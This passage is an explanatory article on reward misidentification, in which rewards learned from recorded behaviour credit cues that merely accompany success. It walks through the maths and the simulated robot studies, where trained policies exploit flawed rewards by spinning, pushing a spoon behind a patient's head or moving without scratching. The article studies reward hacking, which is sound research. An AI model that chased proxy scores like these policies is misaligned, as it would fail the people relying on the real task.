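# Reward misidentification: when a reward learned from fixed data credits cues that merely accompany good behaviour

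## How a learned reward comes to credit the wrong feature

Reward misidentification is a machine learning failure in which a reward function inferred from recorded behaviour accurately judges new recordings of the same kind, but a system trained to maximize that function behaves badly. The usual cause is a feature that accompanied good behaviour in the recordings without contributing to it, such as a background object or the speed of a robot's arm. The function rewards this feature, and the system then pursues it at the expense of the task. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) defined the term in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, which they describe as the first systematic study of the problem in learned rewards. Researchers had already seen related failures in programs that copy an expert's actions and in robots that imitate from images.

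### States, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system improves by acting and receiving scores. At each step, the environment is in some *state*, the system takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action, and the *return* is the sum of these numbers over one full attempt at the task. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

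*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) described the roads around Pittsburgh in these terms. Each of more than 300,000 road segments was a state, and each turn at an intersection was an action. The reward, in this case a cost, was whatever mixture of time, safety, stress and fuel taxi drivers care about. Nobody had written that mixture down, and the drivers probably could not have done so. Robotics has the same difficulty. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that even pushing a peg into a hole takes a non-trivial reward function when it is judged from camera images.

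Researchers infer the reward from examples. A *demonstration* is a recorded execution of a task by a person or a competent policy. A *preference pair* is two executions with a label that marks the better one. The *true reward* is the function that scores behaviour by how well it achieves the intended task. The *learned reward* is the function inferred from data and used in place of the true reward, and the network that computes it is a *reward model*. In controlled studies, the experimenters know the true reward and hide it from the learner, so they can check afterwards what the learner got wrong.

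### Three ways to infer a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from demonstrations to a reward under which they make sense. In the version of Ziebart and colleagues, every path has a vector of feature counts f (for the taxis, 22 counts such as miles on each type of road and number of left turns), and its reward is the weighted sum θ·f. The model assumes that drivers choose paths with probability

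P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) adds up the exponentials over all possible paths, so that the probabilities sum to one. Equally good paths are equally likely, and better ones exponentially more so. Among all distributions that match the observed feature counts, this one has the maximum entropy, which is to say that it commits itself to nothing further. To find the weights, the algorithm climbs the gradient of the log-likelihood:

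gradient = (average features in the demonstrations) − (expected features under the model)

Training raises the weight on interstates if drivers take them more often than the model predicts, and lowers it if they take them less often. It stops when the predicted and observed averages agree. Ziebart and colleagues note that the model then performs as well as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator's true weights, provided that the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features. This result covers only the environment that supplied the counts, and it doesn't determine the weights. Ziebart and colleagues call recovering the weights an ill-posed problem, since many settings, including all zeros, make the demonstrated paths optimal.

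Some of that ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes no decision, and neither does *potential-based shaping*, which adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. EPIC, a measure of distance between reward functions, ignores both for that reason. Gleave and Toyer warn that other differences do change the best policy, though perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited. A demonstrator's data cannot settle those differences, and a newly trained policy can reach the states where they matter.

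Preference learning starts from comparisons instead. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched two short clips and marked the one they preferred, or marked the two as equal, or gave up on the comparison. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns rewards into the probability of such a choice:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

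Here r(A) is the total reward over execution A. The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who wins. Equal totals give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. The learner looks for the reward function that maximizes the product of these probabilities over all the labelled pairs.

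*Adversarial imitation* goes back to Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They showed that inferring a reward and then optimizing it amounts to matching the distribution of states and actions that the expert encounters. Exact matching is useless with a small set of recordings, because the policy would have to avoid every state that the recordings happened to miss. Their practical algorithm therefore uses a *discriminator* D, a network trained to tell demonstrations from the agent's own behaviour. In the form used by Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, training adjusts D to maximize

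E_expert[log D(s)] + E_agent[log(1 − D(s))]

and the agent receives the reward R(s) = −log(1 − D(s)). A state to which D gives 0.9 earns 2.3 points; a state at 0.1 earns 0.1. Some texts turn the convention round, among them *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where a high output marks the agent and the reward is −log D. Either way the two networks train against each other, ideally until D can do no better than 0.5 everywhere.

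For a given agent, the best possible D(s) is p_expert(s) / (p_expert(s) + p_agent(s)), which compares how often the state appears in the expert's data and in the agent's. The formula has no term for the task. If the experts made their recordings under a brighter lamp, brightness alone separates the two sets, and the discriminator can rely on it. Żołna and colleagues argue that this reliance grows during training. A clumsy agent differs from the expert in how it does the task, but as it improves those differences shrink, leaving only irrelevant ones to tell the two apart.

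### An example with two features

Suppose that a robot has to put cups on a shelf. Let x₁ be the number of cups that end up there and x₂ the number of times the gripper opens. The learned reward has the form

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and the true weights are (2, 0): two points per cup, nothing for opening the gripper. In every recording the gripper opens exactly once per cup, so x₂ = x₁.

Substitute, and the learned reward becomes (w₁ + w₂)x₁. The Bradley–Terry likelihood then depends on the sum of the weights and on nothing else. With enough pairs the sum settles at 2, but (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−5, 7) all fit equally well. Something other than the data has to choose among them, and a common choice is a weak penalty on large weights. The squared penalty w₁² + w₂² is smallest at (1, 1), where it equals 2, against 4 for the true weights. So the learner divides the credit evenly between cup and gripper.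 (If the labels contain no noise at all, the likelihood keeps rising as the sum grows, and the penalty fixes the size of the weights as well. The even division stays.)

The reward model has perfect held-out accuracy, which is the share of unseen examples from the same source that it ranks correctly. On any new pair of executions with x₂ = x₁, it ranks the one with more cups higher, as the true reward does. But a policy trained on this reward can score higher without placing any cups. Opening an empty gripper five times in mid-air, (0, 5), has a true reward of 0 but scores 5, while placing one cup properly, (1, 1), scores 2.

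The credit was divided evenly only because the two features had the same scale. If the gripper's sensor instead logs three pulses per opening, then x₂ = 3x₁, although the robot behaves exactly as before. The data now require w₁ + 3w₂ = 2, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are (0.2, 0.6). Of the 2 points for a placed cup, 0.2 come from the cup and 1.8 from the pulses, so the pulses get 90 percent of the credit. In general, a cue k times as large as the causal feature gets a share of k²/(1 + k²). Opening the gripper five times without placing a cup produces 15 pulses and scores 9 points. Rescaling the inputs to a common size would restore the even division, but the cue would still get half the credit.

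*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes the same situation in general terms. The reward depends on one feature and not on a second, but the two are highly correlated in the training data, so a learner that only minimizes its error can treat the second as a cause of the reward.

Even ten million more recordings of the same kind would not show how to divide the weight between the two features. Each has x₂ = x₁, so it constrains only the sum w₁ + w₂, and the likelihood doesn't depend on the difference w₁ − w₂. The held-out recordings also have x₂ = x₁, so the accuracy on them is high even if the learned reward credits the wrong feature.

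A few exceptions, however, can change the learned weights substantially. Suppose the data include ten pairs in which one execution nudges a cup onto the shelf with the side of the arm, (1, 0), and the other opens the gripper on nothing, (0, 1). People prefer the cup nine times out of ten, which is about what the true reward predicts. The learned rewards of the two executions differ by w₁ − w₂, and odds of nine to one put that difference at ln 9, or about 2.2. Together with w₁ + w₂ = 2, this gives weights of about (2.1, −0.1). Ten pairs can have this much effect because the ordinary data don't counteract them, and the penalty that does is weak. The correction is less certain with a neural network than with this linear sum, because the network may memorize the ten exceptions and keep using the cue for everything else.

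Inverse reinforcement learning can produce its own exceptions to the correlation, because its gradient compares the demonstrations with the behaviour the model predicts. Suppose the reward starts with the wrong weights, (1, 1), on cups placed and gripper openings. Every demonstration places one cup, and the robot can either place a cup or open an empty gripper five times. The model predicts the second option 95 percent of the time. Its expected features are (0.05, 4.81) and the demonstrated ones are (1, 1), so the gradient is (0.95, −3.81), which raises the cup weight and sharply lowers the gripper weight. This correction requires an environment or simulator in which the two features can vary separately, and it happens only while someone is still updating the reward. A model fitted once to a fixed set of preference pairs and then frozen gets no such correction.

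### Four sources of the error

The gripper is an invented example of *cues that always move together*. Elapsed time is a real one, because it rises with progress throughout a recording of smooth, successful work. The same error can also occur when two features don't match perfectly, and the remedy may then be different.

A learned reward can credit the wrong feature when the data show *a causal feature over only part of its range*. Let d be the position of a spoon relative to a mouth, positive in front of the face, and let the true reward be −|d|. If every recording approaches from the front, −|d| and −d are equal throughout the data, but they differ behind the mouth. At d = −0.3 the true reward is −0.3, while a learned reward of −d gives +0.3, more than the 0 it gives when the spoon reaches the mouth. Tien and colleagues found a reward of this sort in a simulated feeding robot, which moved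 its spoon behind the patient's head. Deleting irrelevant inputs does not fix this error, because no irrelevant feature causes it, but adding recordings from behind the mouth might.

A learned reward can also credit the wrong feature when there are *causes the model cannot observe*. If the cup count is removed from the robot's inputs, only x₂ remains, and it takes the full weight of 2. Exceptions no longer correct the fit, because a learner without access to the cup cannot distinguish them from mislabelled pairs. They only shrink the weight on the gripper. Tien and colleagues tested this with the feeding task by hiding the food from the reward model. The resulting policy succeeded in 4.0 percent of trials, against 97.3 percent when the reward model had all the causal features. Yet a policy trained on the true reward, with the same restricted view, succeeded in 99.0 percent. The robot could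 therefore feed someone without observing the food, but judging whether the feeding had gone well required observing it.

Finally, some *cues are easier to learn than the goal*. The pulse counter was a small example, because a larger input needs a smaller weight. Żołna and colleagues observe that a discriminator may find irrelevant visual features easier to exploit than relevant ones, and that strong regularization, the standard remedy for overfitting, would then make the problem worse. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect that a policy will tend to learn a substitute goal instead of the real one when the substitute uses simpler features, suits the network's built-in biases, or gives feedback at more steps. They found such a bias in an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When offered a yellow gem and a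 red line, it went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, although training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape. This result concerns a policy, so it bears on reward models only by analogy, but reward models are neural networks too and I know of no reason to expect them to be free of such biases.

### What counts as reward misidentification

Tien and colleagues call a learned reward misidentified when it has low error on held-out data from the same source, but a policy that optimizes it does badly by the true reward. A reward with high error on that data is an ordinary bad fit, which a test set would catch. If the policy does well, the misplaced credit may not matter. For example, rewarding the robot for opening its gripper does no harm as long as it cannot open the gripper without placing a cup. Optimization exposes the error because it searches for the highest-scoring behaviour,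 which may be very different from anything in the recordings.

A policy can also fail because the reinforcement learning went wrong. Tien and colleagues therefore check whether the learned reward scores the bad policy above one trained on the true reward. If it does, the optimization worked and the fault is in the reward.

### Causal confusion in behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning uses no reward. It trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the current observation, as one would train any classifier. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate how this can fail with a driving program whose camera shows both the dashboard and the road. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the program learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded braking very well but is useless on the road,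 where the light comes on only after the program has braked. A copy of the program with the dashboard masked out drives well, so the extra information made the imitation worse.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by letting the policy observe the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number in a corner of the screen. Policies predicted held-out expert actions with almost no error whether or not they saw the previous action, but those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw it had the lower held-out error but also the lower score in play. De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in earlier results from Wang and colleagues on simulated driving. Access to the car's past positions improved prediction (a perplexity of 0.834 against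 0.989, where lower is better), but the distance driven fell from 268.95 to 144.92 and collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49. The collision counts vary widely, so the drop in distance is stronger evidence.

Their remedy is to intervene. Switching the brake light on or off by hand and watching the expert shows that the light does not affect the braking. In practice they train a single network that can run with any subset of its inputs switched off. To choose the subset, they either ask the expert about the states on which the candidate policies disagree most, or run the candidates and compare their returns. Later methods require less intervention. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with the previous action as a misleading cue and does not need access to the environment during training. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State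 Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, choose which inputs to mask by varying only the state in which an episode begins.

Causal confusion and reward misidentification share a deceptive symptom, low held-out error followed by bad behaviour, but they cause it differently. A cloned policy goes wrong when its own actions break the correlation between the cue and the expert's behaviour. When a reward is misidentified, the optimizer searches for behaviours that score highly, which steers it toward precisely those the reward overvalues.

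### Goal misgeneralization

In *goal misgeneralization*, the reward is correct but the policy learns the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that gives 10 points for reaching a coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

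The reward function rewarded getting the coin throughout, so it correctly gave these runs low scores. A misidentified reward would have scored them highly. Someone monitoring a system in use can therefore detect goal misgeneralization by continuing to score its behaviour, but a misidentified reward will give high scores to the behaviour that should raise concern. The two failures can also occur together. Tien and colleagues note that even when the learned reward is perfect, the policy can still learn a spurious correlation of its own.

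Exceptions help here as well. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. But it is hard to predict how many exceptions a task needs. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, they varied the cheese's position within a region around the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. For reward learning, Chen and colleagues built three gridworld tasks in which the spurious pattern held in only 90 percent of the training environments. Across the benchmark that includes these tasks, ordinary preference learning still learned the spurious goal fairly often.

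*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives. Ordinary training maximizes the average return, so rare environments have little influence. *Regret* is the shortfall from the best return achievable in a given environment, and a minimax policy minimizes the largest expected regret, however rare the environment that causes it. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes the average return but cannot occur under the minimax objective. In gridworld tests, existing regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralization better than standard training, although they did not always find the minimax policy. These results assume that regret is computed from the true reward. Under the cup-stacking robot's misidentified reward, a policy that placed every cup properly would incur regret because it could have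 earned more by opening an empty gripper.

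## Accurate reward models that failed in three simulated robot tasks

The example of the cup-stacking robot assumes two features that match exactly. Tien and colleagues looked for the same failure in ordinary preference data, with no planted misleading cues. They fitted reward models to as many as 52,326 labelled comparisons in three simulated robot tasks, then trained policies on those rewards. Conditions were favourable, since the labels contained no mistakes and the inputs included everything the true reward depends on. The best-trained reward models ranked 93 to 98 percent of unseen pairs correctly. The policies succeeded in 10, 60 and 1 percent of trials in the three tasks, compared with 83, 99 and 97 percent for policies trained on the true reward.

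### The tasks and the data

Reacher comes from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated environments. An arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target without using more force than it needs. Its true reward at each step is

R = −(distance from fingertip to target) − (size of the torques)²

The other two tasks come from Assistive Gym, which simulates robots that care for patients. In Feeding, the robot carries food on a spoon to a patient's mouth. The true reward combines the distance between spoon and mouth, the size of the robot's actions, and the amount of food that reaches the mouth or falls on the floor, with further terms for the patient's comfort, such as whether food hits them. In Itch Scratching, the robot scratches a given spot with a tool. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the spot, the point of contact has moved by more than a minimum distance since the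 previous one, and the force stays below a limit.

The reward models received short lists of numbers instead of images. Reacher has 13 inputs, and the true reward depends on five of them: the three coordinates of the vector from target to fingertip, and the two torques. The other eight, which Tien and colleagues call distractors, give the angles and angular velocities of the joints and the position of the target. Feeding has 40 inputs, including 21 distractors, and Itch Scratching has 42, including 23 distractors. An engineer would not find any of these strange to include, since joint angles and the position of the patient's head are normally used to describe such a scene.

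To make the data, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward. They recorded it at six noise levels, with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 that each action would be replaced by a random one, so the recordings ranged from expert to entirely random. A program then labelled each pair of recordings by comparing their true returns. Every recording was paired with every other, so 40 recordings gave 780 pairs, 120 gave 7,140, and 324 gave 52,326. A separate set of 60 recordings supplied 1,770 test pairs.

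Most of these comparisons are probably easy. If the six noise levels contribute equally, about five in six pairs compare recordings from different levels, and the less random recording will usually have the higher return. A reward model could therefore rank many pairs correctly using almost any feature that distinguishes controlled movement from random movement. The test pairs have the same composition, so a high score on them doesn't show that the model has learned the features that matter.

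The reward model was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, fitted with the Bradley–Terry model. Tien and colleagues stopped training it once the validation error had not fallen for ten passes through the data. They then froze the reward and trained a policy on it for a million steps with standard reinforcement learning algorithms, using soft actor-critic (SAC) in Reacher and proximal policy optimization (PPO) in the other two tasks. For comparison, they trained another policy the same way on the true reward.

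### High accuracy, failed policies

The table gives results for the largest dataset, averaged over three random seeds. In the last two columns, the first number is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for the policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned return | True return |
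|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 |

The Reacher model got about 60 of the 1,770 test pairs wrong, which is good by the usual standards of machine learning, but the arm trained on it almost never reached the target.

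The learned returns show that the fault lies in the rewards, not in the reinforcement learning. In Feeding, the learned reward gives 277 points to the policy that often fails and 124 to the one that succeeds 99 times in 100, so a better optimizer would not switch from the first policy to the second. It might find a third policy that scores higher still and feeds people properly, but nothing in the learned reward makes that likely. The learned reward scored the worse policy higher in all three tasks at all three dataset sizes, and also in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task that Tien and colleagues tested alongside them.

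In Half Cheetah, where a simulated animal has to run forwards, the same check gave a different result. With 780 pairs, the learned reward scored the worse policy at 1,608 and the better one at 1,101, so the reward was at fault. With 52,326 pairs, it scored them at 191 and 816, which is the correct order. The policy trained on it still succeeded in only 33 percent of trials, against 86 percent for the reference, and without the learned returns this would have looked like another misidentified reward. Tien and colleagues attribute the failure to the reinforcement learning, and expect that more careful tuning and longer training would fix it. They suspect the reward was easy to learn because it depends on essentially one feature, forward speed, which was among the inputs.

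More data raised held-out accuracy in all three tasks but substantially improved the policy only in Feeding. There, accuracy rose from 0.891 to 0.960 to 0.976 as the dataset grew, and the success rate rose from 5.7 to 43.7 to 60.3 percent. In Itch Scratching, accuracy rose from 0.869 to 0.928, but success rose only from 0 to 1.3 percent. In Reacher, increasing the dataset from 7,140 to 52,326 comparison pairs raised accuracy from 0.962 to 0.966 and success from 5.3 to 10.0 percent, but the average true return fell from −11.9 to −42.7.

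### The cue behind each behaviour

The Reacher arm folded itself up and spun. To find out why, Tien and colleagues computed saliency maps, which show how much the learned reward changes when each input changes slightly. They compared these maps with how much each input varied while the policy was running. The learned reward rose slightly with the angular velocity of both joints, which was weakly and positively correlated with the true reward in the training data.

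A weak preference for speed was enough to outweigh reaching the target because speed can rise far above its values in the recordings. Suppose that a reward gives 1 point for each unit the fingertip moves closer to the target and 0.02 points for each unit of angular velocity. In the recordings, the distance varies by 0.2 units and the velocity by 5. The distance then accounts for up to 0.2 points and the velocity for up to 0.1, so the reward ranks most recordings sensibly. But an arm that spins at a velocity of 50 gets 1 point at every step, five times the most it could gain by reaching the target. These numbers are invented, but the saliency and range maps show the same combination of a small slope and a very large range.

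The Reacher reward had other faults. It increased with one coordinate of the distance to the target when it should have decreased. It penalized torque at the first joint, which causes the spinning, but rewarded torque at the second joint at nearly every moment. Spinning was therefore still rewarded, even though the penalty at the first joint partly discouraged it.

In the Feeding task, the robot pushed its spoon into, past and behind the person's head. The learned reward used a signed distance where it should have used an absolute one. In the saliency map, the reward's slope along one coordinate of the spoon's position was nearly constant, when it should have changed sign at the mouth.

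The robot in Itch Scratching moved its joints in circles without scratching. The learned reward rose steeply with two coordinates of the distance between the tool and the itch, and with the last two of the arm's seven degrees of freedom. These slopes hardly changed during an attempt, but scratching requires them to change, because whether another movement of the arm is useful depends on where the tool is, where it last touched the skin and how hard it is pressing.

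### What made the learned rewards better or worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time, starting with the *distractors*, or irrelevant inputs. When they removed the eight distractors from Reacher, the reward mostly penalized the torques, as it should, and the arm performed better. Removing distractors generally helped, but not in Feeding, where the main error concerns the vector from spoon to mouth. That vector is a causal feature, so it remains an input after the 21 distractors are removed.

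The results for *model capacity*, the size of the network, are less clear. An earlier workshop paper, *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), had described learned rewards as highly sensitive to increasing capacity. The fuller study found that larger networks did not reliably help. Only Feeding with the largest dataset improved steadily as the network grew. In Reacher, with the same number of pairs, performance rose at first and then dropped below that of the smallest network. On small datasets, larger networks did worse, as one would expect from ordinary overfitting, which tended to show in the validation accuracy.

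For *label noise*, Tien and colleagues simulated people who fall short of perfect comparison in four ways. Their formula extends the Bradley–Terry model with two constants, β and γ:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(β·R(B)) / (exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B)))

Here R is the sum of the true rewards in a recording, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^(H−t), where H is the last step. The perfect judge has an infinite β and always picks the better recording. The *stochastic* judge has β = 1 and is often wrong when two recordings have nearly equal values of R, but rarely when the values are far apart. The *myopic* judge has γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps before the end counts for about 37 percent of its value. The *skipping* judge gives no answer if both recordings are poor. The *mistaken* judge gives the wrong answer in a random 10 percent of cases.

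Noise made the policies much worse, but test accuracy stayed high. Reward models trained with stochastic and skipping judges matched or exceeded the accuracy of those trained with the perfect judge, yet produced far worse policies. Reward models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse behaviour than models trained on less data with an accuracy of 0.985, so anyone choosing a reward by validation accuracy would have chosen the wrong one. This comparison is the study's strongest single piece of evidence that held-out accuracy does not predict the quality of the policy.

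The stochastic judge mislabelled only 2.7 percent of the medium dataset and 2.9 percent of the large one. Even so, adding more of this data appeared to make the results worse, and noise and distractors together did more damage than either alone. One possible explanation is that a stochastic judge errs on close pairs, which may be the only pairs whose recordings differ in a causal feature but not in how random the movement is. If so, a small share of wrong labels could spoil a large share of the useful ones while barely affecting the easy comparisons that make up most of the test set. Tien and colleagues did not test this explanation.

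*Hidden causes* did the most damage in Feeding, where success fell to 4.0 percent when the reward model could not observe the food, compared with 99.0 percent for the true reward with the same restricted view. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, since it could observe the distance, but spilled the food on the way. Saliency maps show that the reward model put more weight on one joint angle and two components of the action, none of which affected the true reward, and on one coordinate of the distance between the arm and the mouth. The reward model with full information in this comparison led to 97.3 percent success, far more than the 60.3 percent in the main results, so the two figures evidently come from different fits. Both models had access to all the causal features, so the gap between them is a reason to be cautious about any single success rate in Feeding, but it is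 too small to explain the fall to 4 percent.

In Itch Scratching, the robot still could not scratch even with more data, larger networks, no distractors, perfect labels and complete information. Performance rose dramatically when Tien and colleagues added one input, called *scratched*, which indicates whether the robot has just performed a valid scratch. This input adds no new information, because it combines the tool's position, its previous position and the force, which were already available. Without it, a network has to learn that contact counts only if the tool has moved and isn't pressing too hard. A rule such as "closer is better" needs only a few variables and holds throughout most recordings, and Tien and colleagues suspect that the reward model learns rules like this and never learns the more complex one. The main obstacle in this task was that the true reward was hard to express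 in terms of the relevant inputs, rather than the presence of irrelevant ones.

### Leaving the training data

A reward model that is nearly correct for the behaviours it was fitted to can be badly wrong for others. Tien and colleagues measured this in two ways. The first used the KL divergence, which grows as two probability distributions become less alike. They estimated it between the states and actions in the reward model's training data and those the policy encountered. The training data included the expert's recordings, so a policy that learned to do the task as the expert did would probably stay close to that data.

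| Comparison | Divergence with the easier condition | Divergence with the harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding: without or with distractors | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Itch Scratching: without or with distractors | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| Reacher, medium dataset: perfect or stochastic labels | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| Reacher, large dataset: perfect or stochastic labels | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Feeding with distractors: perfect or stochastic labels | 4.7 | 13.2 |
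| Feeding without distractors: perfect or stochastic labels | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Feeding: all causal features or some hidden | 4.7 | 45.7 |
| Itch Scratching: with or without the *scratched* input | 8.6 | 15.6 |

The harder condition usually increased the policy's divergence from the data, and hiding the food increased it almost tenfold. The two exceptions were distractors in Feeding, which did not increase the divergence, and noisy labels in Reacher with the large dataset, which slightly reduced it. The Feeding result agrees with the finding that removing distractors did not help. A high divergence is therefore a useful warning sign, but a low value does not show that the reward is correct.

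The other measurement used EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores harmless differences such as scale. EPIC compares two functions on a chosen set of states and actions, and the choice of set changed which reward came out closer to the true one. On the reward model's training data, the Feeding reward trained with stochastic labels was closer to the true reward than the one trained with perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the states and actions the policy encountered, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). Network size produced the same reversal. A network with three layers of 256 units was closer to the true reward than the standard network on the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the policy's states and actions (0.707 against 0.598). These differences are modest, especially those for stochastic labels, but in both comparisons the change that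 improved the fit to the training data made the reward less faithful in the states the policy visited.

Hidden causes were easier to detect. With the food removed from its inputs, the learned reward had an EPIC distance of 0.684 from the true reward even on the training data, compared with 0.165 for a reward with full information. Computing EPIC on the training data would have revealed this problem before policy training, but that requires the true reward, which nobody has outside a controlled study.

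Since bad policies tended to stray from the training data, Tien and colleagues tried penalising them for it. They trained a discriminator to tell training data from policy behaviour, used it to estimate the divergence, and subtracted the estimate from the learned reward with weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. None of the weights helped, and the policies became even worse. The discriminator was itself a fixed, learned function, so policy optimisation could find behaviour that it scored favourably, just as it found behaviour that the reward overvalued. The result doesn't rule out every such penalty, since this discriminator was not updated as the policy changed, and Tien and colleagues expect that others could work. In a preliminary experiment, updating the reward itself on new comparisons did not remove the misidentification either.

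### How far the result carries

The data were simplified in two ways that should have made the task easier, so neither weakens the finding that accurate rewards can fail. A program labelled the pairs from the true reward, whereas people would have made errors, probably less regular than the four simulated kinds. The inputs were short lists that contained the right quantities, which a reward model working from camera images would have to extract first. The narrow range of recordings is a more serious limitation. All of them came from an expert policy with random actions mixed in, and the 52,326 pairs in the largest dataset involve only 324 executions. Recordings that showed the spoon behind the head, or an arm spinning fast far from the target, might have removed two of the three failures. In Reacher, however, Tien and colleagues compared their recordings with ones from successive stages of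 a policy's training, and theirs worked at least as well.

Three seeds is also a small sample, so the difference between 5 and 10 percent success in Reacher could easily be chance, though the difference between 10 and 83 percent is harder to explain by chance.

Later researchers seem to have built new tests instead of rerunning these three tasks. Chen and colleagues studied the problem in gridworlds. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to pick out the relevant parts of the state and trains the reward to ignore the rest, which would not affect the signed distance in Feeding. In the closest follow-up on preferences, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues deliberately planted a cue. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in every training comparison for a given task the larger cube had the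 same colour. On new pairs with the familiar colours, a standard preference model for picking up the cube was right 98 percent of the time. With the colours swapped, it was right 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. For pushing the cube, the figures were 100 and 98.7 percent. Even a perfect correlation in the data does not always mislead a reward model, and it is not obvious why it did for picking up the cube but barely did for pushing it.

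Other recent work found that held-out accuracy can be a good guide to how well the resulting policies perform. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, fine-tuned a vision-language model to score robot episodes from 1 to 5 for progress. They used the original model and several versions from different stages of training as rewards in three simulated manipulation tasks. The correlation between accuracy on held-out episodes and policy performance was 0.83.

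The two studies are compatible. Lee and colleagues compared models that ranged from untrained to fully trained, and across that range a better model will usually give a better policy. Tien and colleagues looked mostly at models that were already above 90 percent accuracy, where the remaining differences did little to predict what the policy would do. Unlike Tien and colleagues, Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a policy that had already learned from demonstrations, so it probably spent more of its time near familiar behaviour. This does not guarantee safety, since *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies that acted on the wrong object more often during training even as their task success rose.

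For language models, the evidence falls between these two results. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data in which they had flipped different shares of the labels. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the others as imperfect copies of it. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and the quality of the policy was 0.75 when the policy picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 when it was trained with PPO. Copies with similar accuracy could still give quite different policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly found that scores on its benchmark strongly predicted how well a reward model selects among finished responses, but that the results of reinforcement learning also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models. It makes sense that accuracy is more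 informative when picking from a fixed set of responses, since this puts less optimization pressure on the reward than training a policy to produce whatever scores highest.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training a language model applies the reward only to responses from the current policy, so accuracy on other responses may be misleading. However, when Wen and colleagues replaced the benchmark's responses with samples from the model they were about to optimize, the correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO and fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-several selection. The quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, accuracy was most informative on pairs that compared a very good response with a middling one, presumably because a policy under strong optimization soon produces mostly good responses. Samples taken before training would contain few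 good responses. Similarly, recordings of the untrained arm in Reacher would not have included fast, sustained spinning unless random actions happened to produce it.

Hwang and colleagues found that reward accuracy and policy success were more closely related when they measured accuracy on a task absent from the training data, with a correlation of 0.92. The experiment compared only four training methods, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but it fits the pattern in the EPIC results. Agreement with the true reward helped predict policy success when the test included behaviour unlike that in the labelled data.

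## Image-based rewards that memorised irrelevant blocks

A reward computed from camera images can draw on every object and colour in view, far more than the short lists of numbers that Tien and colleagues used. In 2019 and 2020, Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind studied such rewards in simulated robot arms trained by adversarial imitation, in which a discriminator learns to tell the expert from the agent and its output serves as the reward. When they added two irrelevant blocks to a lifting task, the standard method failed, largely because the discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay in each demonstration. Their fix, Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning (TRAIL), stops the discriminator from telling expert and agent apart in frames where neither has started on the task.

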